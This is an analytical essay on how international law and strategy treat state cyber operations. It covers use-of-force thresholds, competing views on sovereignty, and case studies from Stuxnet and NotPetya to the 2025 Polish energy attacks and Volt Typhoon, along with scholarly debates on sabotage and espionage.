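France does not rule out treating a cyber operation as a use of force when it causes no physical damage. It would consider who was behind the operation, how deep the intrusion went, what effects it had or was meant to have, and what kind of target it hit. France also says that penetrating military systems to compromise its defences could be a use of force, which might cover an intrusion that has not yet damaged anything. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, the Netherlands also accepts that force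 need not have physical effects, and looks at how serious and far-reaching the consequences are and whether the operation was military in nature.

The African Union's approach is narrower. Its general test refers to expected physical damage, injury or death, though the Union also gives the example of an operation that "permanently disables" critical infrastructure. Because the shutdown lasts only two days, it would probably fail this test too.

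France allows that an armed attack could consist of "considerable physical or economic damage", such as an infrastructure failure that paralyses large parts of the country's activity. The Congressional Research Service says that economic coercion or hardship is not an armed attack. Treating economic loss as an armed attack is a problem because states often inflict it on each other openly. If a large enough loss qualified, a trade embargo could entitle its target to go to war.

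If economic loss is ignored, blowing up a warehouse looks like a conventional attack and wiping a country's bank records does not, even though the wiping might do more harm. France tries to count such harm without also counting embargoes by asking whether the consequences are comparable in scale and severity to those of physical force. Embargoes are excluded because they involve no weapon, but officials must still compare kinds of harm that have no common measure. A two-day outage at one station would fall far short of that standard. France also says that a use of force may not amount to an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible, and the outage's effects would be both.

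### When force permits self-defence

Even if the victim concludes that the shutdown was a use of force, states disagree about whether that permits self-defence. The United States holds that any illegal use of force does, a position that CCDCOE's *Self defence* calls an outlier. France and the African Union follow the court and reserve self-defence for the gravest cases.

Under the court's approach, a state can suffer a use of force and still have no right to respond with force. It may take countermeasures, which France expressly allows in response to a cyber operation that amounts to force, but these must remain peaceful. An attacker who understands the rule could exploit this gap by doing damage that hurts the target but falls short of an armed attack. The American view closes the gap, but it gives two states exchanging minor uses of force a legal ground for exchanging larger ones.

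In practice the two views are closer than they look. Both sides in the Nicaragua case accepted that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, whatever provoked it. By the time investigators have traced the hackers, the power station is running again, so the victim would find it hard to argue that a missile strike was necessary to defend the station. The American position would give the victim more legal freedom to respond if the shutdown were still going on or another were about to follow.

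France also narrows the gap by accepting that several operations, each too small to be an armed attack, might together be one if their combined effects are grave enough. It reserves a right to strike first, in exceptional circumstances, against a sufficiently serious attack that is imminent and certain. The African Union considers the right to act before an attack controversial and prefers to keep exceptions to the ban on force narrow.

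A rule that counts small attacks together should worry a state that makes many of them. But it also makes the threshold harder to know in advance, since nobody has said how many two-day shutdowns would cross it.

### Spying and the three camps on sovereignty

Peacetime espionage is not a use of force under any of these tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the traditional reasoning is that international law permits whatever it does not forbid, and the law on force does not forbid spying. The Service has reservations only about espionage in which someone physically enters the other state's territory without consent, which spying over a network does not involve.

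But an act can fall short of force and still be unlawful. If merely entering a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty, much ordinary spying is illegal, and the victim may respond with countermeasures. Kurosaki sorts governments into three camps on this question.

| Camp | Members | Hackers copy files and leave | Hackers shut the power station for two days |
|---|---|---|---|
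| Any unauthorised access is a breach | African Union, France | Breach | Breach |
| Only harmful effects count | Tallinn Manual 2.0, Japan | Usually no breach | Breach, because the station stopped working |
| Sovereignty is not accepted, or not clearly accepted, as a separate rule | Britain, United States | No breach for Britain; unclear for the United States | For Britain, unlawful only if it breaks another rule; unclear for the United States |

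He attributes the division to states' interests. A strict rule protects a state from intruders but also restricts its own hackers. States that are mostly targets therefore gain from it, while states that are good at breaking into foreign networks prefer to remain free to do so. This explanation fits the membership fairly well, though France belongs to the strict camp despite having offensive cyber forces.

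The African Union's paper supports Kurosaki's classification. It affirms that "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure in another state's territory is unlawful, and it rejects any minimum level of harm. The rule depends on where the computers are, so it covers a private company's machines as well as a ministry's. But Kurosaki also presents the strict view as a basis for countermeasures, and the African Union has reserved its position on whether a victim may respond to such access with an otherwise unlawful act.

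It is less clear that France belongs there. France states in its paper that "any cyberattack" against French digital systems breaches its sovereignty, as does any effect that a state produces on French territory by digital means. That would cover quiet copying only if copying counts as a "cyberattack", which not all writers accept. Elsewhere in the paper, France says more cautiously that cyberattacks "may" violate sovereignty. Kurosaki's reading is plausible, since France does not require any particular harm, but a French government could still use the wording to argue that its own spies do nothing unlawful.

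The second camp accepts that sovereignty is a rule but finds a violation only when an operation causes physical damage or a loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions, such as running an election. Kurosaki, who has advised the Japanese government, places Japan in this camp based on its 2021 submission to the UN. He points out that the position leaves Japan room for its new policy of entering foreign systems to neutralise threats. The position also gives AI models little protection against theft, since the owner's system keeps working afterwards.

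Britain takes the clearest position in the third camp. In speeches by two attorneys general and in its own UN submission, it has declined to accept that customary law yet contains a separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace. CCDCOE at one point listed it as the only state to have adopted that view. Britain relies instead on a broad reading of the ban on intervention. Because the power station's attacker made no demand, British lawyers would struggle to say which rule the shutdown broke unless they could call it coercive or a use of force. Without a breach, Britain could not take countermeasures.

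The United States has avoided taking a side. It told the UN, in the paper in CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2021)*, that discussing how states understand their obligations promotes predictability. But on sovereignty, according to Kurosaki, it said only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances". The Pentagon's general counsel had earlier leaned towards the British view.

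Kurosaki believes that customary law is moving towards the first camp. The African Union speaks for 55 states, and Austria argued in 2024 that industrial cyber espionage can also breach sovereignty. He argues that the rule can survive even though states keep breaking into each other's networks, including China and Russia, which both publicly defend sovereignty. Citing the Nicaragua judgment, he says that a violation does not weaken a rule if the violator denies the conduct instead of claiming a right to it. China denied taking the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government in 2015, so on this argument the rule was left intact.

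That answer works only if the rule already exists. In the same judgment the court held that a *new* customary rule needs both a settled practice among states and their belief that the law requires it, and states have no settled practice of refraining from cyber espionage. The African Union would reply that the rule is not new, because the old duty to respect another state's territory covers the computers there. Much therefore depends on whether a ban on unauthorised access is a new rule or an application of an old one, and governments have not agreed on that either. A former director of the CIA and the NSA called the theft of the personnel records "honorable espionage work", which suggests that not everyone considered it unlawful.

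### The United Nations and the next Tallinn Manual

A UN group of government experts agreed in 2013 that international law applies to what states do with computers. States have argued since about how it applies. Another group failed to reach consensus in 2017, partly because some members thought that spelling out the right of self-defence would militarise cyberspace.

A working group open to every UN member then met from 2021 to 2025, but it also ended without agreeing on a threshold for force. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, a chapter in a UN research institute's study of the talks, report that Brazil, Finland, the Netherlands and Britain wanted specific language on the threshold, while Israel and Russia resisted it because views differed too much. The group's final report recorded "diverse views" on sovereignty, which is some evidence that no camp has won yet.

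States also disagreed about whether they needed new law. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba were among those that wanted new binding rules to fill gaps in the existing ones. The European Union, Japan, Australia and others thought existing law was sufficient and wanted to work out how to apply it. Brazil and the Philippines thought the two approaches were compatible, since discussing the existing rules might eventually lead to new ones.

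A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, took over and began work in 2026. Gronke and Steinbrecher write that Russia and Iran asked for a separate group on international law, while the United States, Canada and France wanted legal questions to be part of all the discussions. If the mechanism proceeds by consensus, as its predecessors did, any government that benefits from an unclear threshold can help keep it unclear.

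The Tallinn Manual is changing too, with CCDCOE sponsoring a third edition to cover state practice since 2017. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced contributions on the peaceful settlement of disputes (*Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual*, 2025), but Kurosaki was still citing the second edition in July 2026. A new edition could report state practice more fully, but it cannot settle points on which governments disagree.

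They will also have few precedents to work from. Delerue (2020) observed that no state or international organisation had ever publicly and unequivocally called a cyber operation a use of force, let alone an armed attack. Governments have good reason to avoid the label, because a state that applies it to another state's operation invites others to apply it to its own.

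## Sabotage as damage short of open war

Governments that will not call a cyber operation a use of force or an armed attack often call it sabotage, the deliberate weakening or destruction of a system or its output. A state at war normally fights openly to make its enemy give way, whereas a saboteur need not compel anyone and usually prefers to stay unknown. Sabotage is aimed mainly at things, although people may die when those things fail. War and sabotage still overlap, as Stone showed with the raids on Schweinfurt, so sabotage usually, but not always, falls short of open war.

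A useful test for telling sabotage from espionage is whether the operation impairs what the target system does for its owner. Spies change small things too, for instance by adding a hidden account or deleting the record of a visit, but they leave the system working as before. Copying a plant's blueprints is espionage, while altering them so that the next plant fails is sabotage, even though the intruder changed only a file.

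### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious code that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the kind that reactors and bombs use, and they break easily. According to Segal in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*, the aim was to slow Iran's nuclear programme by damaging them. Journalists traced the operation to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

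The plant had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the code in. The code occasionally ran the centrifuges at harmful speeds, then left them alone for weeks. During these attacks, the control room saw readings recorded during normal operation. Iran's centrifuges were an old design that often failed anyway, so engineers who found a few more broken ones would naturally suspect bad parts or their own mistakes. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analyzed the code, concluded that its makers could have wrecked many centrifuges at once but preferred to wear them out slowly. A saboteur has the same cover wherever machines fail routinely, as chips do in AI training runs.

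This disguise also makes the damage hard to measure. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies inspectors' reports, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Some of those would have failed without Stuxnet. Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary more. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but they were judging their own side's operation. Sceptics replied that Iran's enrichment had recovered steadily. One of them, Ivanka Barzashka, argued in 2013 that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

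In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad played down the damage, admitting only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. He did not claim that Iran had suffered an armed attack. A government that fears looking weak may help a saboteur keep the operation quiet.

Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber weapons favour strong states and defenders, and that anonymity does not undermine deterrence. Many commentators concluded the opposite. The designers needed detailed intelligence about one plant, engineers who understood centrifuges, and machines to test the code on. Few states have all of these, so he thought such operations add slightly to the power of states that are already strong. The complexity also makes defence more feasible than people suppose.

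On deterrence, Lindsay found that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact. The United States and Israel had reason to fear what would follow if they bombed Natanz, so they chose a means that they could deny. Iran had in effect deterred an air raid but not sabotage. The same caution limited the damage, because faster destruction would have given the attackers away. (They did bomb Natanz in June 2025, by which time they evidently thought the risk worth taking.)

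In a later talk at the Hertie School, Lindsay treated Stuxnet more as part of two decades of intelligence campaigns than as a separate act of cyber warfare. If he is right, the number of centrifuges damaged is an incomplete measure of its value to the attackers, which also included making Iranian engineers doubt their own equipment.

### NotPetya and an insurance claim

In June 2017 attackers hid destructive code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The code, NotPetya, displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread by itself and reached much of the world through companies with offices in Ukraine. It infected 10,000 machines at Merck, an American drug maker, within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck cyberattack damages don't fall within policy exclusion for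 hostile/warlike action* (2023). The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

Wiping computers across Ukraine fits the definition of sabotage. The damage to Merck is less clearly sabotage. Nothing suggests that the attackers meant to reach the company, but they did release code that spread regardless of borders.

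Merck asked its property insurers to cover losses of about $1.4 billion. They refused, arguing that the Russian government was responsible and that the policies excluded loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" (Simpson Thacher, *War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage For Malware Claims*, 2022). A trial judge ruled for Merck in January 2022. In May 2023 the New Jersey Appellate Division agreed that the insurers had not shown that the exclusion applied. By then eight insurers were still disputing $699,475,000 (Sams, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*, 2023). The judges read the clause as requiring military action, according to Carrier Management (2023), and thought that applying it to Merck's claim would have "stretched the meaning of 'hostile' to its outer limit".

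The judges were interpreting a contract, not the UN Charter, so a government could call NotPetya a use of force without contradicting them. They did not have to decide who wrote NotPetya, because they read the clause as not applying to the attack even if a government was behind it.

The ruling does show that American judges, reading the word in its ordinary sense, did not consider destructive code "warlike" when it hit a civilian company, even if a state had released it. They stressed that Merck was a noncombatant and that the attack lay outside any armed conflict. A Ukrainian arms maker with the same policy might have lost, because Russia was then backing a war in eastern Ukraine. The judges also had no precedent for applying such a clause to a cyberattack, as the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary points out. Merck settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could rule. By then,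 Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to write separate exclusions for serious state-backed cyberattacks, which spares them from proving that an attack was war.

### Power cuts in Ukraine

The group that Western governments blame for NotPetya had already attacked Ukraine's power grid. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the controls of three regional power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to American investigators who went to help. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours.

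In December 2016 a second attack cut off power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The attackers used Industroyer, which the Slovak security company ESET describes as malware that could communicate directly with grid equipment. Later analysis of the code suggested that they had also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable safety devices so that equipment would be damaged when engineers switched the power back on.

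Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the first attack within days. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over both power cuts and NotPetya. No court has tested the charges, but security companies had independently linked the operations to the same group, which they call Sandworm. President Petro Poroshenko said in December 2016 that Russia was waging a "cyberwar" against Ukraine. Ukraine had by then been fighting Russian-backed forces for more than two years, so he was describing one part of an existing conflict.

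### The attack on Polish energy sites

Poland was at peace when attackers struck its energy sites on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, lists the targets as at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. At the farms, the attackers ruined the controllers' software, which cut communication with the grid operator but did not stop the flow of electricity. At the large plant, security software blocked code meant to wipe the computers.

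CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, describes a second heat and power plant, serving 50,000 residents, where the attackers shut down a steam turbine. The operators responded quickly and nobody lost heating.

Officials disagreed about how close Poland had come to a blackout. Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said the country had been close to one (Krychkovska and Oliynyk, 2026, *Poland came very close to blackout in December due to Russian cyberattack*). Two days later, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the infrastructure "was never threatened for a moment" (Newsmax, 2026, *Polish PM*). CERT Polska found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. Its analysis is better evidence than either politician's remark, and it supports Tusk on the farms. British officials later said that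 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That is close to the number of customers who buy *heat* from the large plant, so the officials may have confused the two, or they may have had unpublished evidence.

Investigators also disagreed about who did it. CERT Polska traced the servers and routers used in the attack to a group that belongs to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to European Pravda's *У Польщі вважають, що хакери розвідки РФ причетні до кібератак на енергооб’єкти* (2026), which cites Reuters. ESET attributed the destructive code with medium confidence to Sandworm, which belongs to the GRU. *ELECTRUM*, by the American industrial security company Dragos, attributes the attack with moderate confidence to the group behind the Ukrainian power cuts. CERT Polska thought the similarities in the code were too general to settle whether Sandworm took part. The findings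 may be compatible, since ESET acknowledged that one group could have broken in and another done the damage.

On 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB and imposed sanctions. Identifying the agency affects how defenders interpret other intrusions, though it doesn't change which state was responsible. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google, told Reuters that if the FSB group was responsible, it had moved from long-term spying to destruction. In that case, owners who had found the group in their networks and assumed it was only spying would have to reconsider.

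The victims and their allies used different labels for the attack. CERT Polska compared it to arson. Gawkowski called it "sabotage by Russia" and added that "digital tanks are already here". In the EU's *Cyber / Russia*, the member states condemned "disruptive sabotage operations". The Polish foreign ministry made the strongest legal claim. In the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026), it described the sanctions as a response to actions "violating international law", but did not say which rule had been broken. None of these officials called the attack a use of force or an armed attack. Only Gawkowski's remark about tanks hinted at a military response, and the actual response was sanctions.

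### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) offers an explanation for why operations like these so often achieve less than people expect. A saboteur working over a network must secretly turn the victim's own system against its owner. He wants speed, intensity (the amount of harm done) and control over the effects, but Maschmeyer argues that gaining more of one tends to mean losing some of both the others. Doing great harm requires reaching sensitive systems and learning how they work, which takes time. If the saboteur hurries, he makes mistakes, and the defender may notice him or the code may do something he did not intend. The more harm he attempts, the more likely he is to be discovered or the effects are to spread. Maschmeyer tested this on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that cyber operations had been of limited use.

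| Operation | Preparation | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Years | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | It damaged only the intended plant, but spread until researchers found it |
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months | Up to six hours without power | Engineers took back control by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Probably most of a year | About an hour without power | The apparent attempt to damage equipment failed |
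| NotPetya | A few months | About $10 billion | Very little outside Ukraine |
| Poland, 2025 | Weeks at some sites, perhaps nine months at the large plant | Ruined controllers and a brief turbine shutdown | Security software blocked the code at the large plant |

Most of these cases fit. The Polish attack is also a small example of haste. When the first version of the destructive code failed at an energy company, the attackers built two altered versions less than an hour apart, and ESET thinks both probably failed too.

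NotPetya fits Maschmeyer's argument less well. Its makers prepared it fairly quickly and did enormous harm, so they gave up only control. This supports the weaker claim that an attacker cannot have speed, intensity and control together, but it counts against Maschmeyer's stronger claim that improving one tends to weaken both of the others. NotPetya succeeded if Russia only wanted to hurt Ukraine's economy, but it did not make Ukraine change course.

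Jason Healey, whose test for cyber war was whether anyone had died, rejected Maschmeyer's conclusion that cyber operations have limited utility. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) argued that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) granted that states can use cyber operations in many strategic contexts. But he held that the trade-offs result from secret exploitation itself, so the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

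That reply is persuasive for a state that starts planning when a crisis begins, but a state that broke in years earlier has already done the slow part and can act quickly if it still has access. Using language models to write code may also shorten the preparation. CERT Polska found that a language model had probably written part of the code used against the Polish manufacturer. The model's method of destroying files, apparently chosen for speed, was slower than the obvious one, though this is weak evidence of what better models could do. Finding out how a particular plant works would still take time.

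The evidence is also skewed, because researchers can study only sabotage that someone noticed. If Stuxnet had not spread to other computers, Iranian engineers might have kept blaming faulty parts. An operation can also disappoint its planners and still be their best choice. Stuxnet did not stop Iran's programme, but the realistic alternatives were bombing the plant or leaving it alone.

### When sabotage becomes an armed attack

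The first Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, and that some thought it an armed attack. Stuxnet had wrecked machines. The attack in Poland did far less physical damage, so it was almost certainly too small to meet the court's test of scale and effects.

The Polish operations might have looked different if homes had lost heat. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* calls them "potentially lethal physical sabotage". Firing a missile is still an attack if it misses, so failure alone should not excuse a saboteur. But the victim would have to show what the saboteur intended, and the evidence here is mixed. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers meant to cut off heating. ESET found that the code it examined attacked ordinary computers and had no function aimed at industrial equipment, although other tools in the operation might have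 had one.

The nearest precedent is the mining of the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf in April 1988, which badly damaged the ship and injured ten sailors. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response, and Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice. In 2003 the judges did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence. A secret act that kills nobody might therefore be an armed attack if it is grave enough. The United States still lost its self-defence argument, partly because its evidence that Iran had laid the mine was suggestive but not conclusive.

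The judges also considered whether the incidents that the United States complained of together amounted to an armed attack, and found that they did not. France accepts that cyber operations that are not armed attacks individually can add up to one. This principle would matter most to a victim of sabotage that never does much harm at once. Ukrinform's *NATO says Russia's actions will not deter allies* reports that NATO members already describe Russian sabotage, violence and cyber operations as parts of one "intensifying campaign". But to claim self-defence on that basis, they would have to prove that Russia was behind each incident they counted and that the total harm was grave. Both are harder to prove when each attack is small and the saboteur hides its role.

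## Espionage, and access that could later do damage

Saboteurs usually have to spy first, but most spying never leads to damage. A broken system attracts attention and yields no more secrets, so a spy has good reason to leave it working. Governments protest in public and expel or imprison the spies they catch, but they rarely treat espionage as grounds for using force, and they go on spying themselves.

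### Why states put up with spying

Nearly every state with the means spies on its rivals, so a government that punished espionage as harshly as sabotage would soon face the same treatment. In Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, a debate about how to classify cyber conflict, US Cyber Command historian Michael Warner describes a tacit bargain. Each side knows the other is spying and tolerates it, because neither wants to give up the secrets it steals or maintain the constant vigilance needed to stop every foreign spy.

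The bargain has limits. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who spent a year as a scholar in residence at the NSA and Cyber Command, points out that Soviet and American services expected rough treatment from each other but left family members alone. He thinks intelligence services keep to such rules when the diplomatic harm from breaking them would outweigh the value of what they might learn.

Spying can also reassure, because a government that can see its rival is not preparing to attack has less reason to strike first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to check each other's missiles. Those satellites could not damage the missile silos they photographed, but an intruder in a computer network can often damage the systems he is spying on, so his spying reassures nobody unless the victim believes he only wants to look.

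### Three large thefts

In 2015, intruders took personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran background checks for security clearances. Applicants had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, which would help a foreign intelligence service recruit or blackmail them. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary warned that the records might also expose CIA officers who pose as diplomats. Those officers might have no file at OPM, so China could perhaps identify them by checking which embassy staff were missing. Its author said he did not know whether the CIA's cover was that easy to break.

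Michael Hayden, the former CIA and NSA director, called the theft "honorable espionage work" and blamed his own government for failing to protect the records. The Hill's *Ex-CIA head* quotes him as saying that, given a chance at the Chinese equivalent, "I would not have thought twice." He did not deny that the loss was serious, but he argued that the United States could hardly condemn another state for doing what it would have done itself.

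American politicians were less forgiving in December 2020, when investigators found that hackers had inserted malicious code into software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company. Many government agencies and businesses used its program to manage their networks, and the hackers had been exploring some of those networks for months. The United States and Britain later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied it. Senator Dick Durbin called the hack "virtually a declaration of war", and Senator Marco Rubio wanted retaliation beyond sanctions, according to Insurance Journal's *Suspected Russian Hack of U.S. Government* (2020). Air Force Times' *No 2 Senate Democrat Russia hack a virtual invasion* (2020) reports that Durbin said a day later that he was not calling for "all-out war".

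Most specialists called the SolarWinds hack espionage. Tom Mahnken, a former Pentagon official, applied Clausewitz's definition of war in Breaking Defense's *Calling SolarWinds Hack Act of War Just Makes It Worse* (2020) and found that nobody had tried to compel the United States to do anything. The hackers' restraint supports him. The Aspen Institute noted that they got into about 18,000 targets but went further in only a few hundred. NotPetya's makers had also hidden their code in a software update, but they wiped whatever it reached. The SolarWinds hackers had a similar opportunity and used it to read files, which is much better evidence of their purpose than how they got in.

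Vindman (2021), in *Is the SolarWinds Cyberattack an Act of War?*, argued instead that the hack was an act of war if the United States said it was. Governments do choose their own labels, but calling the hack an act of war would have changed how the United States might respond without changing what the hackers had done.

American officials said in late 2024 that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies in the United States. The group copied records of who had called whom and intercepted some communications of people in government and politics. It also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, which could show China which of its agents the FBI was watching. China denied involvement.

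The scale alarmed Congress, but this was also a familiar kind of espionage. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity, observes in Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6* (2018) that the United States has itself compromised telecommunications networks overseas to collect secrets.

### Political and commercial espionage

Hayden's defence of the OPM theft works only if both sides steal the same sort of thing, and the United States says they do not. It accepts political espionage, in which a government steals secrets to guide its decisions about defence and diplomacy, but condemns commercial espionage, in which a government steals from foreign companies to help its own companies compete. In 2013, after reports that the Chinese military was hacking American businesses as well as government offices, Hayden said the hacking highlighted a difference between American practice and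 that of other states (GW Today's *Former CIA Director Stresses Risk of Cyberattacks* (2013)).

In January 2014 President Obama put in writing the rule that American agencies must not collect trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. That May, prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American metals, nuclear and solar companies. In 2015 China accepted a similar rule in an agreement with the United States.

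The distinction is hard to apply because it depends on who uses the information. An intruder copying a company's files looks the same whether the files will go to a trade minister or to a competitor. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had targeted Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. American officials replied that they gathered economic intelligence for policymakers and did not hand trade secrets to American firms, a claim Petrobras had no way to check.

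Many company secrets also have military value. A government that steals the design of a jet engine may want it for fighters, airliners or both. *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (Rovner, 2019) treats both stealing intellectual property and using it to catch up militarily as ordinary competition between intelligence services. Commercial and military espionage are even harder to tell apart when the state owns the companies that benefit.

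Critics can also object that the American rule favors the United States. A country whose companies already lead the world gains less from stealing designs, so it gives up little by promising not to. That doesn't make the rule bad, since the target of commercial theft may lose a market it spent years building. But the American advantage helps explain why other governments don't regard the distinction as neutral.

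### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that American agencies accuse of pre-positioning, has broken into companies that hold few secrets worth stealing. Its victims are mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and some are small firms. Several victims are in Guam, a Pacific island with American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan.

CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes a typical intrusion. The hackers first study the organisation, its network and its staff. They enter through a flaw in a router, firewall or remote-access system, then look for an administrator's password. With it they reach the server that holds everyone's login details, copy its database, and try to crack the passwords on their own machines. They then use the stolen accounts to log in like employees. In some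 cases they seem to have avoided doing so outside working hours, when a login would look odd.

Then they do very little. They return occasionally to copy the password database, so that they keep their access when staff change passwords. At one organisation they probably took it from three servers over four years. They had been inside some networks for at least five years. They also tried the manufacturers' default passwords on industrial equipment, and in one case they got into one control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies warned that such access could let them tamper with the cooling of server rooms or disrupt energy and water controls.

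The agencies have high confidence in their judgment of the group's purpose. The best evidence is how little the hackers took. A spy who spends years in a water company's network and copies mostly passwords seems to want the access itself. But Volt Typhoon deletes some of the logs that would show what it did, so investigators may have missed other thefts. An intelligence service might also want to know how American bases get their power and water, even if it had no plan to cut them off.

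China publicly denies the accusation. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva four months earlier, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning. If they were right, China was already using the access to warn the United States before anyone had used it to do damage.

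Volt Typhoon doesn't fit well as either espionage or sabotage. Stealing passwords is literally espionage, but the hackers wanted them mainly to keep their access. The operation is not yet sabotage, because the pumps and power lines still work.

### What the victim can and cannot see

When a power company finds that an intruder has been using an administrator's account, investigators can often work out how he got in and which machines he visited, but not whether he came to spy or to prepare for sabotage. Destructive code would strongly suggest sabotage, but a careful saboteur would not leave it on the network for years, and may not write it until war is close. Volt Typhoon rarely uses malware once it is inside a network.

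| Case | What the intruders took | What the same access might have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OPM | Background files on more than 21 million people | Altering or deleting the files |
| SolarWinds | Documents and emails from selected victims | Wiping computers at thousands of organisations |
| Salt Typhoon | Call records, some communications, wiretap information | Interrupting telephone service |
| Volt Typhoon | Mostly passwords, as far as investigators could tell | Disrupting power, water and transport |

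The intruder's purpose can also change, because a government that sent him to collect information may later order him to do damage. The FSB group that Britain and the EU blame for the attack on Polish energy sites may have switched from spying to doing damage in this way. A victim who correctly identifies an intruder as a spy therefore knows what he is doing now, but only a little about what he will do in a crisis.

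Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* explains why this uncertainty could make two states fear each other even if neither wants a fight. International relations scholars had long described a "security dilemma", in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. Buchanan's version for computer networks has three parts.

1. A state that wants the *option* of a damaging cyber operation must break in early to prepare it. It may intend to use the option only if attacked.
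2. A state may also break in purely for defence, to find out what the other side's hackers are planning.
3. Any intrusion into an important network threatens its owner, because the intruder could go on to steal secrets or do damage.

The network's owner cannot see which of these motives applies. According to Buchanan, officials will judge by how far they trust the other state, how important the network is, and how dangerous they think intrusions are in general. Those are sensible things to consider, but they reflect the victim's fears more than the intruder's orders.

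The second part is the least familiar, and an extract from the book gives an example. To stop a group of Chinese hackers, the NSA broke into five of the computers they worked from. It found the group's tools and a list of future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. Buchanan calls this kind of intrusion genuinely defensive, but a Chinese official who discovered it would have had no particular reason to agree.

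The United States has also prepared to carry out sabotage. The *Washington Post* reported in June 2017 that President Obama had responded to Russian interference in the 2016 election by approving a plan to plant code in Russian networks for possible later use. Defense One (2017) pointed out that such implants would look offensive to Russia, which might then take "defensive" measures that threatened the United States.

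### Objections to Buchanan

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, thinks Buchanan defined the problem too narrowly, because states seldom break into networks just to protect their own. China's industrial spies want economic and military gains, and Stuxnet's makers wanted to stop an Iranian bomb. She adds that fear of intrusions also has domestic causes, since military commands want larger budgets and security companies want customers. These motives are relevant to any warning about pre-positioning, though they do not show that a particular warning is wrong.

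Jon Lindsay, who studied Stuxnet, accepts that spying and preparation for sabotage are hard to tell apart but doubts that this is so dangerous. A failed act of sabotage exposes the intruder's methods and may end the spying that depended on them, so an intruder with a good source of secrets has reason not to attempt it. Spying and catching spies also teach each side what the other cares about, which may help both avoid worse clashes.

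His point about protecting a source is convincing for cases like SolarWinds, where the hackers were reading government email and would have lost that access by causing damage. It is much less convincing for Volt Typhoon, because this restraint is weakest at the targets that seem least useful to a spy. A water company has little worth reading, so an intruder gives up hardly any intelligence by attacking it.

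In reply to Lindsay, Buchanan cited two cases from the late 1990s in which American officials misread an intrusion. In Moonlight Maze, Russian hackers copied a huge number of unclassified files, and the deputy secretary of defence told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". In Solar Sunrise, three teenagers and a twenty-year-old broke into American military networks for fun in 1998, and officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack.

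In both cases senior officials badly misjudged an intrusion, but the United States did not retaliate with force either time, so the cases are not evidence that misjudgement leads to war. Buchanan concedes this but worries about a mistake during an existing crisis, when officials will have less time and patience.

### Is cyber conflict mainly an intelligence contest?

Lindsay and Rovner both argue that most of what states do to each other in cyberspace belongs to an intelligence contest. Rovner gives such a contest five elements:

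1. Rivals race to collect more and better information.
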